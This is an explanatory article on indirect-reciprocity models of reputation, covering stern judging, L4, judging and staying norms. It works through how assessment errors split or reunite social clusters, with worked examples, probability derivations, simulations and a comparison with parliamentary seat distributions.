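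Under L1 and L2, a bad donor becomes good by helping anyone and stays bad by refusing anyone, whether the recipient is good or bad. If Ada thinks badly of Ben for ever, Ben must therefore refuse everyone else, and so must each person he thinks badly of. The only stationary state besides paradise is then one in which everyone thinks badly of everyone else. Bae and colleagues give a triangle of this kind as an example of an unbalanced stationary state under L1 and L2. It is stationary only if donors never draw themselves as recipients, because people who think well of themselves would "help" themselves, and the others would then think well of them.

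### Counting the balanced configurations

A population of N people has 2^(N−1) balanced configurations. Each of the N − 1 people other than Ada is either on her side or against her, and these choices determine all other opinions. For four people there are 2³ = 8 balanced configurations, out of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible image matrices.

| Configuration | One cluster | Other cluster | Pairs of friends, out of 6 |
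|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (paradise) | Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan | nobody | 6 |
| 2 | Ada, Ben, Cleo | Dan | 3 |
| 3 | Ada, Ben, Dan | Cleo | 3 |
| 4 | Ada, Cleo, Dan | Ben | 3 |
| 5 | Ben, Cleo, Dan | Ada | 3 |
| 6 | Ada, Ben | Cleo, Dan | 2 |
| 7 | Ada, Cleo | Ben, Dan | 2 |
| 8 | Ada, Dan | Ben, Cleo | 2 |

In a group of four, a random donor paired with a random recipient helps every time in paradise, half the time if one person stands against the other three, and a third of the time if two pairs oppose each other. Weak balance allows seven more configurations: six with one pair of friends and two people on their own, and one in which all four are enemies.

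A population of 10 people has 512 balanced configurations and one of 100 has about 6 × 10²⁹, but only one configuration in each case is paradise. The equivalence with balance shows which configurations are stationary, but not which one a population will reach. L4 and stern judging have the same stationary configurations, yet in simulations by Bae and colleagues, large populations usually reach paradise under L4 and split into two clusters of similar size under stern judging.

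## Stern judging on a complete graph: division into two hostile groups

Once opinions under stern judging have settled into paradise or two hostile clusters, only an assessment error can change them. Bae and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where errors are so rare that opinions always settle before the next one. Each error then either leaves the population as it was or moves one person to the other cluster. In the long run, every balanced configuration is equally likely. Nearly all balanced configurations of a large population have two clusters of similar size, so the population is usually divided about evenly.

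### Two runs from paradise

Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan all know one another and every opinion is good. Ben helps Cleo, but Ada makes an assessment error and records Ben as bad. Nobody makes another error. In the first run, Ada ends up in a group by herself.

| Round | Act | Opinions that change | People about whom Ada and the others disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ben helps Cleo | Ada now thinks badly of Ben | Ben |
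| 1 | Ada refuses Ben | Ben, Cleo and Dan now think badly of Ada | Ben, Ada |
| 2 | Cleo refuses Ada | Ada now thinks badly of Cleo | Ben, Ada, Cleo |
| 3 | Dan refuses Ada | Ada now thinks badly of Dan | Ben, Ada, Cleo, Dan |

In round 1, Ada refuses to help someone the other three consider good, so all three now consider her bad. She still considers herself good. When Cleo and Dan then refuse to help her, she considers them bad for refusing a good person, while the others approve. After round 3, Ada and the other three are enemies, the three are friends with one another, and no further round can change any opinion.

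The second run begins with the same error and the same refusal, but the next two draws are different.

| Round | Act | Opinions that change | People about whom Ada and the others disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ben helps Cleo | Ada now thinks badly of Ben | Ben |
| 1 | Ada refuses Ben | Ben, Cleo and Dan now think badly of Ada | Ben, Ada |
| 2 | Ada helps Cleo | Ben, Cleo and Dan think well of Ada again | Ben |
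| 3 | Ben helps Dan | Ada thinks well of Ben again | nobody |

Ada regains her reputation by helping Cleo, whom everyone considers good. Ben then helps Dan, whom Ada also considers good, and this corrects her original mistake. The population returns to paradise. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends only on the random choice of donors and recipients.

### One error moves at most one person

The last column of both tables follows the copying pattern described earlier. After each act, two observers agree about the donor if they agree about the recipient, and disagree otherwise.

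This is enough to show that one error can move only the person who made it. In a balanced configuration, two members of the same cluster agree about everybody, and two members of different clusters disagree about everybody. If neither makes an error, a donor can only take over the status that everybody already has for that pair, so their agreement or disagreement stays complete. The people who made no error therefore keep their places relative to one another. Just after her error, Ada agrees with the rest of her old cluster about everyone except one person. Further rounds can enlarge or shrink this disagreement until it covers everybody or nobody. If it covers nobody, she is back in her old cluster. If it covers everybody, she has joined the other cluster, or formed one of her own if the population was in paradise.

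Bae and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way. They sort the population into five parts: Ada, the old friends she still likes, the old friends she now dislikes, the old enemies she now likes and the old enemies she still dislikes. Members of each part behave alike, so one person can represent each part, however large the population. They then traced every possible sequence of events among those five people, and each ended either in the original configuration or in one where only Ada had changed sides.

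The pattern also gives the probability that Ada changes sides. The number of people about whom she and a former friend disagree rises by one if they agree about the donor and disagree about the recipient. It falls by one if they disagree about the donor and agree about the recipient. These two events are equally likely because any two people are equally likely to meet in either order. The average number therefore stays at its starting value of 1. Since the number ends at either 0 or N, it ends at N with probability 1/N.

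Under stern judging, an error in a population of N people makes somebody change sides with probability 1/N, whatever the sizes of the two clusters. This happens one time in four with four people, while with 100 people, 99 out of 100 errors leave no lasting trace. Bae and colleagues (2025) derive the corresponding result for judging (L8), under which an error inside a cluster of m people splits off the person who made it with probability 1/m. Other clusters play no part under L8, but they do under stern judging, so the probability depends on N rather than m. For example, if Ada wrongly thinks badly of her friend Ben and then sees an enemy refuse him, she comes to think well of that enemy.

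### Why every balanced configuration is equally likely

Take any run of the model and reverse every opinion that Ada holds of other people and every opinion that they hold of her. Leave her opinion of herself alone. The result is another run that stern judging allows, with the same donors and recipients. The update rule shows why:

σ'(o,d) = σ(o,r) · σ(d,r)

- If Ada is the donor, σ'(o,d) and σ(d,r) both change sign, so the equation still holds.
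- If Ada is the recipient and somebody else is judging, σ(o,r) and σ(d,r) both change sign and their product stays the same.
- If Ada is the recipient and judges the donor herself, σ'(r,d) and σ(d,r) both change sign.
- If Ada is a third-party observer, σ'(o,d) and σ(o,r) both change sign.

Reversing Ada's relations turns paradise into the configuration in which she is alone, and vice versa. Reversing them throughout the first run above therefore gives a run that starts with Ada alone and ends in paradise. Ben helps Cleo, and Ada, who should judge him bad for helping an enemy, mistakenly records "good". She then helps Ben, and the other three judge her good because they think well of him. Cleo and then Dan help Ada, who comes to think well of each of them, and all four are friends.

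The two runs need the same draws and one error each, so they are equally probable. The same holds for every other run between these two configurations, and for any two balanced configurations that differ only in which side one person is on. The population is therefore as likely to move from one such configuration to the other as to move back.

If all balanced configurations have the same probability, each one gains exactly as much probability from its neighbours as it loses to them, so the probabilities stay equal. No other long-run distribution is possible, because errors can lead from any balanced configuration to any other by moving one person at a time. As ε goes to zero, the population spends almost all its time in balanced configurations, and each has probability 1/2^(N−1). Bae and colleagues also confirmed this for small populations by computing the long-run probabilities numerically.

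### The case of four people

A population of four has eight balanced configurations, so each has probability 1/8.

| Division | Number of configurations | Long-run probability | Chance that a random pair are friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradise | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| One against three | 4 | 4/8 | 1/2 |
| Two against two | 3 | 3/8 | 1/3 |

The probability that a random pair are friends, averaged over these configurations, is 1/8 · 1 + 4/8 · 1/2 + 3/8 · 1/3 = 1/2. Donors help their friends and refuse their enemies, so they help half the time.

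These frequencies are also consistent with how the population moves between configurations. Of 80 changes of side, about 10 begin in paradise, 40 in a division of one against three and 30 in a division of two against two. Anyone who leaves paradise ends up alone against the other three. When the division is one against three, the lone person moves a quarter of the time, which restores paradise. Otherwise one of the three moves, which produces two against two. The 40 moves therefore lead to paradise 10 times and to an even division 30 times, matching the number of times the population leaves each.

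### Larger populations and the role of numbers

Each person's side is in effect a coin toss, so the probability that two given people are friends is 1/2 in a population of any size. Paradise requires all the tosses to come out the same. Le and colleagues use this comparison to explain the division. Any particular sequence of heads and tails is as likely as any other, but far more sequences have nearly equal numbers of heads and tails than have only heads. Physicists call such an effect entropic. Neither the people in the model nor the stern judging rule favours equal groups.

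| Population N | Probability of paradise | Average difference between cluster sizes | Difference as a share of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 1.5 people | 38% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 2.5 people | 25% |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 8 people | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹ | 25 people | 2.5% |

The difference in size between the two clusters grows as the square root of the population size N, so as a fraction of the population it shrinks as N^(−1/2). In a population of 100, both clusters have between 40 and 60 members about 96 per cent of the time.

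To test this, Bae and colleagues simulated 200 populations of each size. Each started from random opinions and followed stern judging without errors until it reached a balanced configuration. The difference in cluster size, divided by N, fell as N^(−1/2). These simulations cover only the first balanced configuration each population reached, while the argument above covers long-run behaviour under rare errors.

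#### What remains of the starting opinions

In 2012, Oishi and colleagues had already worked out the sizes of the two groups when there are no errors. If each opinion is initially good with probability p, the group sizes are in the ratio p to 1 − p. This is because, after enough copying, every column of the image matrix is either a single person's original column or its reverse, so those who initially thought well of that person end up in one group and those who thought badly of that person in the other.

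For p = 0.5, each member of the population is equally likely to end up in either group, so error-free simulations that start from evenly mixed opinions give the same group sizes as the equal-probability result. For p = 0.7, a population of 100 typically splits about 70 to 30 and stays that way as long as nobody makes an error.

Rare errors slowly remove the influence of the starting state. Each person is equally likely to be the next to change sides, so with 70 people against 30 the next change shrinks the larger group 70 per cent of the time. On average, each change of sides reduces the difference in size by a fraction 2/N. Only one error in N leads to a change, so halving the difference takes about 0.35 N² errors, or about 3,500 in a population of 100. The equal-probability result therefore holds only over a very long run, and a population that starts out friendly can stay unevenly divided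 for much of its history.

### Models in which neighbours correct an error

Paradise is far more secure in another family of balance models, in which people respond to all their acquaintances at once. In *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks*, Antal, Krapivsky and Redner introduced the model mentioned earlier, in which two people never change their relation if this would increase the number of unbalanced triangles. Physicists treat this number as a kind of energy that the population tends to lower.

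Suppose 100 people are in paradise, and Ada and Ben become enemies by mistake. They form an unbalanced triangle with each of the other 98 people. If they make up, all 98 triangles become balanced. No other pair can change its relation. For instance, if Ada and Cleo became enemies, their triangle with Ben would become balanced, but their triangles with the other 97 people would become unbalanced. The mistake therefore always disappears when Ada and Ben's turn comes. Under stern judging, by contrast, it has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving one person isolated.

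The difference is clear when the two update rules are side by side. In the energy model without noise, as Bae and colleagues write it, the new relation between i and j is the sign of a sum over everyone else:

σ'(i,j) = sign of Σₖ σ(i,k) · σ(k,j)

Each term has the same form as the product in stern judging. With 100 people there are 98 terms, so a single mistaken relation has little effect on the total. Stern judging uses only the recipient's term. If Ada is wrong about the recipient, no other term offsets the error, and her disagreement with the others spreads to the donor. The two rules coincide if every pair has exactly one common neighbour, which is impossible on a large complete graph.

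Bae and colleagues compare this to the difference between two standard models in physics. In the Ising model, each site is under pressure from all its neighbours, which creates a surface tension that shrinks small regions of disagreement. In the voter model, each site adopts the opinion of one randomly chosen neighbour, and regions of agreement can still grow, but without surface tension (*Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension*, 2001). Stern judging is like the voter model in that the donor takes on the status of one randomly chosen recipient.

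The starting point also matters more in the energy model than under stern judging. Antal and colleagues found that large populations reach paradise if more than about 65 per cent of relations are friendly at the start, and split into two nearly equal groups if fewer than about 40 per cent are. If 70 per cent are friendly at the start, a large population reaches paradise in the energy model but divides about 70 to 30 under stern judging.

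Paradise in energy models also withstands some continual noise. Vaccario and colleagues describe a calculation by Krzysztof Malarz and Janusz Hołyst for a complete graph in which people sometimes act against their neighbours' pressure. A mostly friendly population stays that way until noise has turned about a tenth of all relations hostile, when the average relation suddenly drops to neutral. The calculation agrees closely with simulations that start from paradise, but it cannot distinguish two equal hostile groups from random relations.

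### How rare errors have to be

Bae and colleagues (2025) assume that the time between errors is much longer than the time opinions need to settle. On a complete graph, everyone judges every act, so about Nε errors occur per round. With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about one error per round.

Opinions take much longer to settle. Oishi and colleagues (2021) found that the time opinions take to change grows as N² rounds. The copying pattern gives exact averages for a single error. If nobody makes another error, opinions settle after an average of (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)) rounds, which is about 510 rounds for 100 people. Most errors disappear sooner, but the few that make someone change sides take an average of (N − 1)² rounds, or about 9,800 for 100 people. The argument for equal probabilities relies on each error running its course before the next one occurs, so the time between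 errors must be much longer than that. With 100 people, ε must be well below one in a million.

The reversal argument also holds for larger error rates, because reversing all of Ada's relations turns each error into an equally likely error. All balanced configurations therefore remain equally likely at any ε, and opinions of others are still good half the time on average. The error rate does affect how much time the population spends in or near balanced configurations.

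One way to measure this is to ask whether two observers who agree about one person also agree about another. In a balanced configuration, they agree about both people or disagree about both. If opinions are random, this happens half the time. Let C be the probability that the two cases match minus the probability that they do not. When one of the two people acts as donor, the recipient is the other one with probability 1/(N − 1), and the two then match unless exactly one observer makes an error. Otherwise the donor copies the status of a third person. In the long run this gives

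C = λ · [1 + (N − 2) · C] / (N − 1), with λ = (1 − 2ε)²,

and therefore C = λ / [1 + (1 − λ)(N − 2)], or roughly 1/(1 + 4Nε) when ε is small. The probability of a match is (1 + C)/2.

| Error probability ε, with N = 100 | Average time between errors | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 round | 60% |
| 0.001 | 10 rounds | 86% |
| 0.0001 | 100 rounds | 98% |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 rounds | 99.98% |

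The two clusters thus remain recognisable at error rates far above one in a million. At ε = 0.0001, the population has usually not yet recovered from several earlier errors when the next one occurs, but it is close to a balanced configuration. At ε = 0.01, little of the division remains.

Uchida and Sasaki (2013) simulated a case of this kind in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, with 100 people, an error probability of 0.01 and 99 per cent of the population watching each act. Everyone started with a good reputation. After 50 rounds, people held nearly the same opinion of any given person, but after 5,000 rounds the image matrix looked random. They explain that stern judging has no mechanism for repairing disagreements between observers. An individual disagreement can still vanish, as Ada's did in the second run, but it is just as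 likely to spread.

Larger populations need smaller error rates to keep the same probability of a match, because more people judge each act. With ε = 0.001, this probability falls from 86 per cent for 100 people to 60 per cent for 1,000, and it approaches one half as the population grows further.

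## Changing one verdict: L4 and staying restore agreement, judging produces many groups

Every balanced configuration is equally likely under stern judging, so a large population is almost never in paradise. L4 has the same stationary configurations on a complete graph and differs in only one verdict. Its observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient as good, while stern judging rates that donor bad. This difference can matter only after an assessment error, before opinions settle again, but it is enough to bring large populations to paradise.

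### How one error can reconcile two clusters

Suppose everyone follows L4. Ada and Ben are friends, Cleo and Dan are friends, and the two pairs are enemies. Cleo helps Dan. Ada should still think Cleo is bad, but she makes an assessment error and judges her good. Nobody makes another error.

| Round | Act | Opinions that change | People whom everyone considers good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Cleo helps Dan | Ada now thinks well of Cleo | nobody |
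| 1 | Ada helps Cleo | Cleo and Dan now think well of Ada | Ada |
| 2 | Cleo helps Ada | Ben now thinks well of Cleo | Ada, Cleo |
| 3 | Dan helps Ada | Ada and Ben now think well of Dan | Ada, Cleo, Dan |
| 4 | Ben helps Ada | Cleo and Dan now think well of Ben | everybody |

In round 1, Ben sees Ada, whom he considers good, help Cleo, whom he considers bad. Under stern judging he would now consider Ada bad, but under L4 he excuses the help and still considers her good. Both sides therefore think well of Ada, and anybody who helps her earns everyone's approval. Other draws can still prevent the reconciliation. If Ben had refused Cleo in round 2, for example, Ada would have considered him bad.

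To see why goodwill tends to spread in a larger population, we can treat each cluster as unanimous and let S be the number of people both clusters consider good.

- If somebody outside this group helps somebody inside it, both clusters see help for a good recipient, and the donor joins the group. Of the N² possible draws of a donor and a recipient, S(N − S) have this effect.
- Another S(N − S) draws pair a donor inside the group with a recipient outside it. If the recipient belongs to the other cluster, the donor refuses, and the recipient's cluster turns against the donor. If the recipient belongs to the donor's own cluster, the donor helps, and the other cluster sees help for somebody it considers bad.

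Under stern judging, the donor loses the other cluster's approval in both cases, so S is as likely to fall as to rise. Under L4, the donor loses it only by refusing, so S rises about twice as often as it falls if the clusters are of similar size. With these odds, a random walk starting at 1 has roughly an even chance of reaching N (paradise) before it returns to 0.

Bae and colleagues enumerated everything that can follow one error under L4. One error can take a population split into two clusters straight to paradise if each cluster has at least two members. An error in paradise puts one person at odds with the others, who still agree about everybody, so the population either returns to paradise or ends up with that person as an outcast. The state with one outcast is the only other state that a single error can reach from paradise, and the long-run share of paradise depends on how the probabilities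 of moving in each direction between these two states compare.

### The exchange between paradise and one outcast as a random walk

Suppose Ada has made an error and the others agree about everybody. Let j be the number of people, including Ada herself, about whom Ada disagrees with the others. In paradise j is 0, and when Ada is an outcast it is N. Each round changes j by at most one. The table gives the number of draws, out of N², that lower or raise j.

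| The others' opinion of Ada | Draws that lower j | Draws that raise j under L4 | Draws that raise j under stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | j(N − j) | j | j(N − j) |
| bad | j(N − j) | N − j | j(N − j) |

Under L4 only a refusal can raise j. If the others think well of Ada, j rises when she refuses one of the j people she dislikes and the others turn against her. If they think badly of her, j rises when one of the N − j people she likes refuses her and she turns against that person. Under stern judging j also rises when somebody she likes helps somebody she dislikes, which L4 observers excuse. If there are 100 people, j = 50 and the others think badly of Ada, 2,500 draws bring her closer to them, while 50 draws push her further away under L4 and 2,500 do so under stern judging.

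Bae and colleagues first solve a simplified walk, in which the others think badly of Ada throughout and only the last step back to paradise restores her reputation. The probabilities of a step up and a step down are then

- P⁺(j) = (N − j)/N², when somebody she likes refuses her;
- P⁻(j) = (j − 1)(N − j)/N² for j > 1, when somebody she dislikes helps somebody she likes;
- P⁻(1) = (N − 1)/N², when Ada helps anyone at all and the others forgive her.

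Let q(j) be the probability that a walk now at j ends with Ada as an outcast, so that q(0) = 0 and q(N) = 1. The value at j must be the average of its neighbours' values, weighted by the two step probabilities. Rearranged, this condition becomes

q(j+1) − q(j) = γ(j) · [q(j) − q(j−1)], with γ(j) = P⁻(j)/P⁺(j).

Here γ(1) = 1 and γ(j) = j − 1 for larger j. Each difference is the previous one multiplied by γ, so the last difference is the first one multiplied by all the γ's in turn:

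1 − q(N−1) = 1 · 1 · 2 · 3 · … · (N − 2) · q(1) = (N − 2)! · q(1)

The left side is the probability that an outcast who mistakenly thinks well of one enemy returns to paradise. On the right, q(1) is the probability that someone one step away from paradise becomes an outcast. Returning is (N − 2)! times as likely as becoming an outcast. Under stern judging, the two are equally likely.

The simplified walk understates the bias because it leaves out most of Ada's chances to regain the others' good opinion by helping someone she likes. Bae and colleagues also solve the full walk, which includes these chances, and find ratios of 15, 82 and 517 for populations of 4, 5 and 6. The percentages in the table come from the same equations.

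| N | (N − 2)! | Full ratio | An error in paradise makes an outcast, stern judging | The same, L4 | An outcast's mistaken good opinion restores paradise, L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 25% | 4.1% | 63% |
| 5 | 6 | 82 | 20% | 0.9% | 72% |
| 6 | 24 | 517 | 17% | 0.15% | 78% |

The ratio grows mainly because paradise becomes harder to leave. With 10 people, only about one error in 3.4 million makes somebody an outcast, compared with one in 10 under stern judging. The true bias is even larger, because an error by somebody in the majority can also bring the outcast back.

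### How large a population has to be

In very small populations, movement back and forth between paradise and the states with one outcast still matters. For four people and ε = 0.0001, Bae and colleagues estimate numerically that paradise has only 61 per cent of the long-run probability, and they attribute the shortfall to this movement. Under stern judging, paradise has 12.5 per cent.

Under L4, the difference in cluster size, divided by N, approaches 1 as N grows, and paradise becomes the usual outcome at a population size of the order of 10. This figure comes from error-free simulations that started from random opinions, like those of stern judging described earlier. The simulations show where a disordered population settles, not how quickly a population already split into two settled clusters would reunite.

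Bae and colleagues offer an argument on that second question for large N. They follow one route from a divided state to paradise and find that its probability falls exponentially with the size of the smaller cluster. The probability of leaving paradise falls much faster, like 1/(N − 1)!, so paradise still dominates in the long run. Because there are many other routes, their calculation underestimates how often the clusters reconcile. The count of people whom both sides like suggests that about half of all attempts succeed once one person has won over both clusters.

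Two models with different assumptions point to the same verdict. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, trace the spread of disagreement to this verdict. As in the first example, where Ada helps Ben, only observers who use the excuse keep agreeing about a good donor who helps a recipient they disagree about.

*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) replaces good and bad with a scale from 0 to 1 and lets donors help to any degree. Everyone starts with the top reputation, apart from small deviations caused by errors. For the leading eight, the growth rate of these deviations depends on how much the verdict on a well-regarded helper changes with the recipient's reputation. The rate is positive for L2, L5, L6 and L8, which lack the excuse, so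 small disagreements grow. It is zero for L1, L3, L4 and L7. The paper's condition for recovery is a negative rate, so for these four norms it shows only that small disagreements do not grow at first.

### Partial adoption

Bae and colleagues propose L4 as a remedy for the division that stern judging causes. A population would probably adopt it gradually. Le and colleagues simulated two ways this could happen, adding one error each time opinions settled.

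In a uniform population, everyone uses the excuse with probability p and judges sternly otherwise. The population reaches paradise once Np is well above 1. With N = 1,000 people, p = 0.01 gives Np = 10, so observers would need to excuse only one such act in 100. A weak bias is probably enough because goodwill spreads through the whole population one person at a time, and the bias acts at every step.

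When k people always use the excuse and the others never do, the difference in cluster size grows almost in proportion to k, and the population reaches paradise only when nearly everybody has adopted L4. The k adopters almost always end up in the same cluster. In populations of 10 with four adopters, Le and colleagues found the adopters split between clusters in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Slightly more than half of the stern judges join the adopters. For a population of 40 with 10 adopters, the formula that Le and colleagues fitted to their simulations gives clusters of about 27 and 13.

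Le and colleagues conclude that a small change by everyone has a larger effect than a complete change by some. Nobody in their mixed population ever changes norms, so the result applies when the remaining stern judges never adopt the other norm.

### Judging: an enemy's enemy stays an enemy

Judging (L8) lacks the excuse, and its stationary configurations are the weakly balanced ones, with any number of hostile clusters. Errors move people between these clusters one at a time. In their 2025 paper, Bae and colleagues distinguish three outcomes in which the clusters change:

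- Fission: somebody leaves a cluster and is then alone.
- Merging: a lone person joins a cluster.
- Migration: somebody moves from one cluster to another.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo form one cluster and Dan and Eve another. Ada mistakenly records Dan as good, then helps him. Dan and Eve now think well of her, while Ben and Cleo turn against her for helping an enemy. Eve helps Ada, and Ada comes to think well of Eve. Ben and then Cleo refuse Ada, and she turns against each of them, which completes her migration to Dan and Eve's cluster. If Dan had refused her before she could help him, she would have thought badly of him again and nothing would have changed. Clusters not involved in the error stay as they were.

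#### Why the probability of fission is 1/m

If Ada misjudges a friend in her own cluster of m people, she ends up alone with probability 1/m. The proof works because dealings with outsiders don't change anyone's opinions, so only draws within the cluster count. For example, if Ada sees a friend she now dislikes refuse an outsider, she still considers the friend bad, because under judging a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad. Under stern judging, the refusal would restore her good opinion of the friend.

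Let i be the number of cluster members about whom Ada disagrees with her friends, again counting Ada herself. As under stern judging in a population of m people, i(m − i) draws raise i and the same number lower it, so the same averaging argument gives 1/m.

The same argument applies to merging. If a lone person mistakenly thinks well of one member of a cluster of m, that person and the cluster agree about one person out of m + 1. They end up agreeing about everyone and become one cluster with probability 1/(m + 1).

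| Who makes the error | About whom | Possible change | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| member of a cluster of m | a friend | ends up alone | 1/m |
| lone person | member of a cluster of m | joins that cluster | 1/(m + 1) |
| member of a cluster of m | an enemy in another cluster | ends up alone | close to 1/m if m is about 10 or more |
| member of a cluster of m | an enemy in another cluster | moves to the enemy's cluster | very small if the clusters are large |

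No simple formula is known for the last two rows, so Bae and colleagues solved a system of linear equations for each pair of cluster sizes. The solutions agreed with direct simulations, except that migration between clusters of about ten people was already too rare for the simulations to measure well.

### How large the giant cluster is

Using these probabilities, Bae and colleagues simulated 2 billion errors in each of 1,000 populations. Each population started from random opinions and first settled into a weakly balanced configuration. In the long run, it contained one giant cluster, which held a substantial share of its members, and many small ones. The initial share of good opinions made no difference.

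They also estimate the size of the giant cluster. Errors in a cluster of K people make its members leave at a rate of about 1/N per error, whatever K is, because members of a larger cluster make more errors in total but each error is less likely to split it. If everyone outside the giant cluster is alone, and there are n₁ such people, they pair up at a rate of about (n₁/N)². Setting the two rates equal gives n₁ = √N. In a population of 100, about 10 people would be outside a giant cluster of 90.

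This estimate does not fit the rest of the paper. If we ignore friendships in the small clusters, two random people are friends with probability about (K/N)². A giant cluster of 90 would therefore make 81 per cent of opinions good, but the paper cites about 30 per cent, from Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, as consistent with its simulations. That would require a giant cluster of about 55. Bae and colleagues' own longer calculation, which includes small clusters of more than one person, approaches about 50 for N = 100, and they report that this agrees with their simulations.

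The short estimate fails because it removes lone people by pairing them but leaves out the resulting pairs. It also leaves out the giant cluster's gains and losses. With N = 100 and n₁ = 10, the giant cluster would lose about 0.01 members per error but regain only n₁/N², or 0.001, so it would shrink until the small clusters held far more than 10 people.

Even a cluster of 50 is hard to explain this way. If each of the 50 people outside it were as likely to join as a lone person is, the cluster would gain about 0.005 members per error and still lose 0.01. People who already have friends should be less likely to join, because they lose the giant cluster's approval by helping those friends. Exact calculations for the smallest clusters show that a lone person who mistakenly thinks well of another lone person becomes friends with them half the time, but someone with one friend does so only 27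 per cent of the time. The evidence for a lasting giant cluster therefore comes from the simulation, not the analysis.

The 30 per cent figure adds little support. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki simulated judging with 501 people and an assessment error probability of 0.1, which means about 50 mistaken verdicts in every round. Opinions never settle into clusters under these conditions, but the cluster calculation assumes they settle after every error.

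### The comparison with parliaments

Bae and colleagues compared the simulated cluster sizes with the number of seats parties held in the parliaments of Germany from 1990 to 2017, the United Kingdom from 1983 to 2019, and Spain from 1989 to 2020. They chose the largest parliaments among European countries with high scores on an index of human freedom. In each country, as in the model, there were very large groups alongside small ones. Hardly any parties in the German parliament held fewer than about 50 seats, which Bae and colleagues attribute to the electoral threshold that keeps small parties out.

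The resemblance is weak evidence that people follow judging. All three parliaments had two large parties for most of these years, while the model produces one giant cluster. A distribution that combines many elections doesn't show how many large parties sat at the same time. Seats also depend on voters and electoral rules, which the model leaves out. Britain's single-member constituencies favour large parties whatever their members think of one another.

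Other processes can also produce many mutually hostile groups. Bae and colleagues mention homophily, where people befriend those who share a trait, and a model in which people inherit social ties from others. They argue that judging differs from these explanations in predicting how often groups split and exchange members.

Those predictions would provide a better test of the model than the distribution of seats. If errors are equally common everywhere, a party of 300 should lose about as many members as a party of 30, and most of those who leave should sit alone before joining anyone else. Records of members who left their parties could show whether this happens. The model assumes for simplicity that every opinion is equally likely to be mistaken, and Bae and colleagues note that a proper comparison with real data would require estimating the actual error rates.

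### Staying: judging with the excuse

Adding the excuse to stern judging gives L4, and adding it to judging gives staying (L7). These four norms cover every combination of two verdicts.

| | Observers turn against a good donor who helps a bad recipient | Observers still think well of that donor |
|---|---|---|
| **A bad donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes good** | Stern judging: two clusters of similar size | L4: paradise |
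| **A bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays bad** | Judging: one giant cluster and many small ones | Staying: paradise |

The excuse has the same effect in both rows. The four rounds that reconciled Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan under L4 would also reconcile them under staying, since nobody refuses to help anybody in those rounds. If Eve were the enemy of all four, she would remain their enemy, because she would see only bad donors helping bad recipients.

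Under staying, a single error can therefore merge two clusters, while under judging it can move only one person. In an example from Bae and colleagues, a population has clusters of three, two and one, and somebody in the cluster of three mistakenly thinks well of somebody in the cluster of two. Under judging, that person may return to the old cluster, end up alone or migrate. Under staying, the two clusters may also become one cluster of five. Such merging can continue until only one cluster is left.

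Bae and colleagues ran 500 simulations from random opinions for each of several population sizes under both L4 and staying. The fraction of runs that reached paradise approached 100 per cent under both norms in populations well above 10 people. They did not publish a random-walk calculation for staying like the one for L4, so the evidence that staying leads to paradise comes from these simulations and from the fact that groups can merge.

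## Missing links: networks in which opinions never settle

The two hostile clusters under stern judging and the paradise under L4 arise on complete graphs, where everybody knows everybody. If links are missing, some people who know the donor do not see the act, and their opinions go out of date. Under stern judging, this can keep a population's opinions from ever settling, even if nobody makes an assessment error.

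### Stern judging on random networks

Oishi and colleagues (2021) simulated stern judging on random networks of up to 400 people, in which any two people are linked with probability p. Opinions start good or bad with equal probability, nobody makes errors, and in each round a random pair of neighbours act as donor and recipient. They measured how many rounds opinions took to reach a stationary configuration, and how far opinions were from one before then.

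To measure that distance, Oishi and colleagues look at triangles, meaning any three people who all know one another. For people i, j and k, they take the product

Φ(i,j,k) = σ(i,j) · σ(i,k) · σ(j,k)

Opinions need not be mutual, so the product can depend on the order of the three people. Each triangle therefore has six products. The imbalance of a population is 1 minus the average of all these products. It is 0 if every triangle is balanced and all opinions within triangles are mutual, and about 1 if opinions are random. A network without triangles has an imbalance of 0 by definition.

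Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo all think well of one another, except that Cleo thinks badly of Ben. Her opinion of Ben enters three of the six products, which are therefore −1, while the other three are +1. The average is 0, so this one unreturned good opinion gives the triangle an imbalance of 1, the same as random opinions would give on average.

Opinions settled quickly when p was close to 0 or 1. At intermediate values the settling time rose steeply with the size of the population, and with more than about 100 people it became too long for opinions to settle in practice. Oishi and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each setting and stopped each after ten million rounds. Their averages cover only the runs that had settled by then, so they understate the settling time at intermediate p. Kuroda, Kaski and Shimada (2023), in *Frustrated opinion dynamics on real networks and its predictors*,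 describe the growth as exponential in N, whereas on a complete graph the settling time grows roughly as N². Paradise is stationary on every network, so a lucky series of draws could still settle opinions, and "never" here means not within any practical time.

Starting close to a settled state does little to help opinions settle. Oishi and colleagues also divided populations into two equal groups and made 99 per cent of opinions match the division. Some of these populations settled, but the others drifted away from the division until they were about as imbalanced as populations that had started from random opinions.

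Missing links cause a different problem in models where people try to reduce imbalance. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model by Deng and colleagues in which a person changes a relation only if doing so leaves fewer unbalanced triangles around them. This model always reaches balance on complete graphs, but it typically gets stuck in an unbalanced state on incomplete networks. Stern judging can't get stuck in this way, with or without missing links.

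### How few links, or how many

In sparse networks, the long-run imbalance depends mainly on N·p², the average number of third-party observers of an act. In dense networks, it depends mainly on N·(1 − p), the average number of people whom a given person does not know. When Oishi and colleagues plotted the imbalance against these quantities, the results for different population sizes fell on the same curve. Opinions settle if either number is below about 1, so the lower boundary lies near p = 1/√N and the upper one near p = 1 − 1/N.

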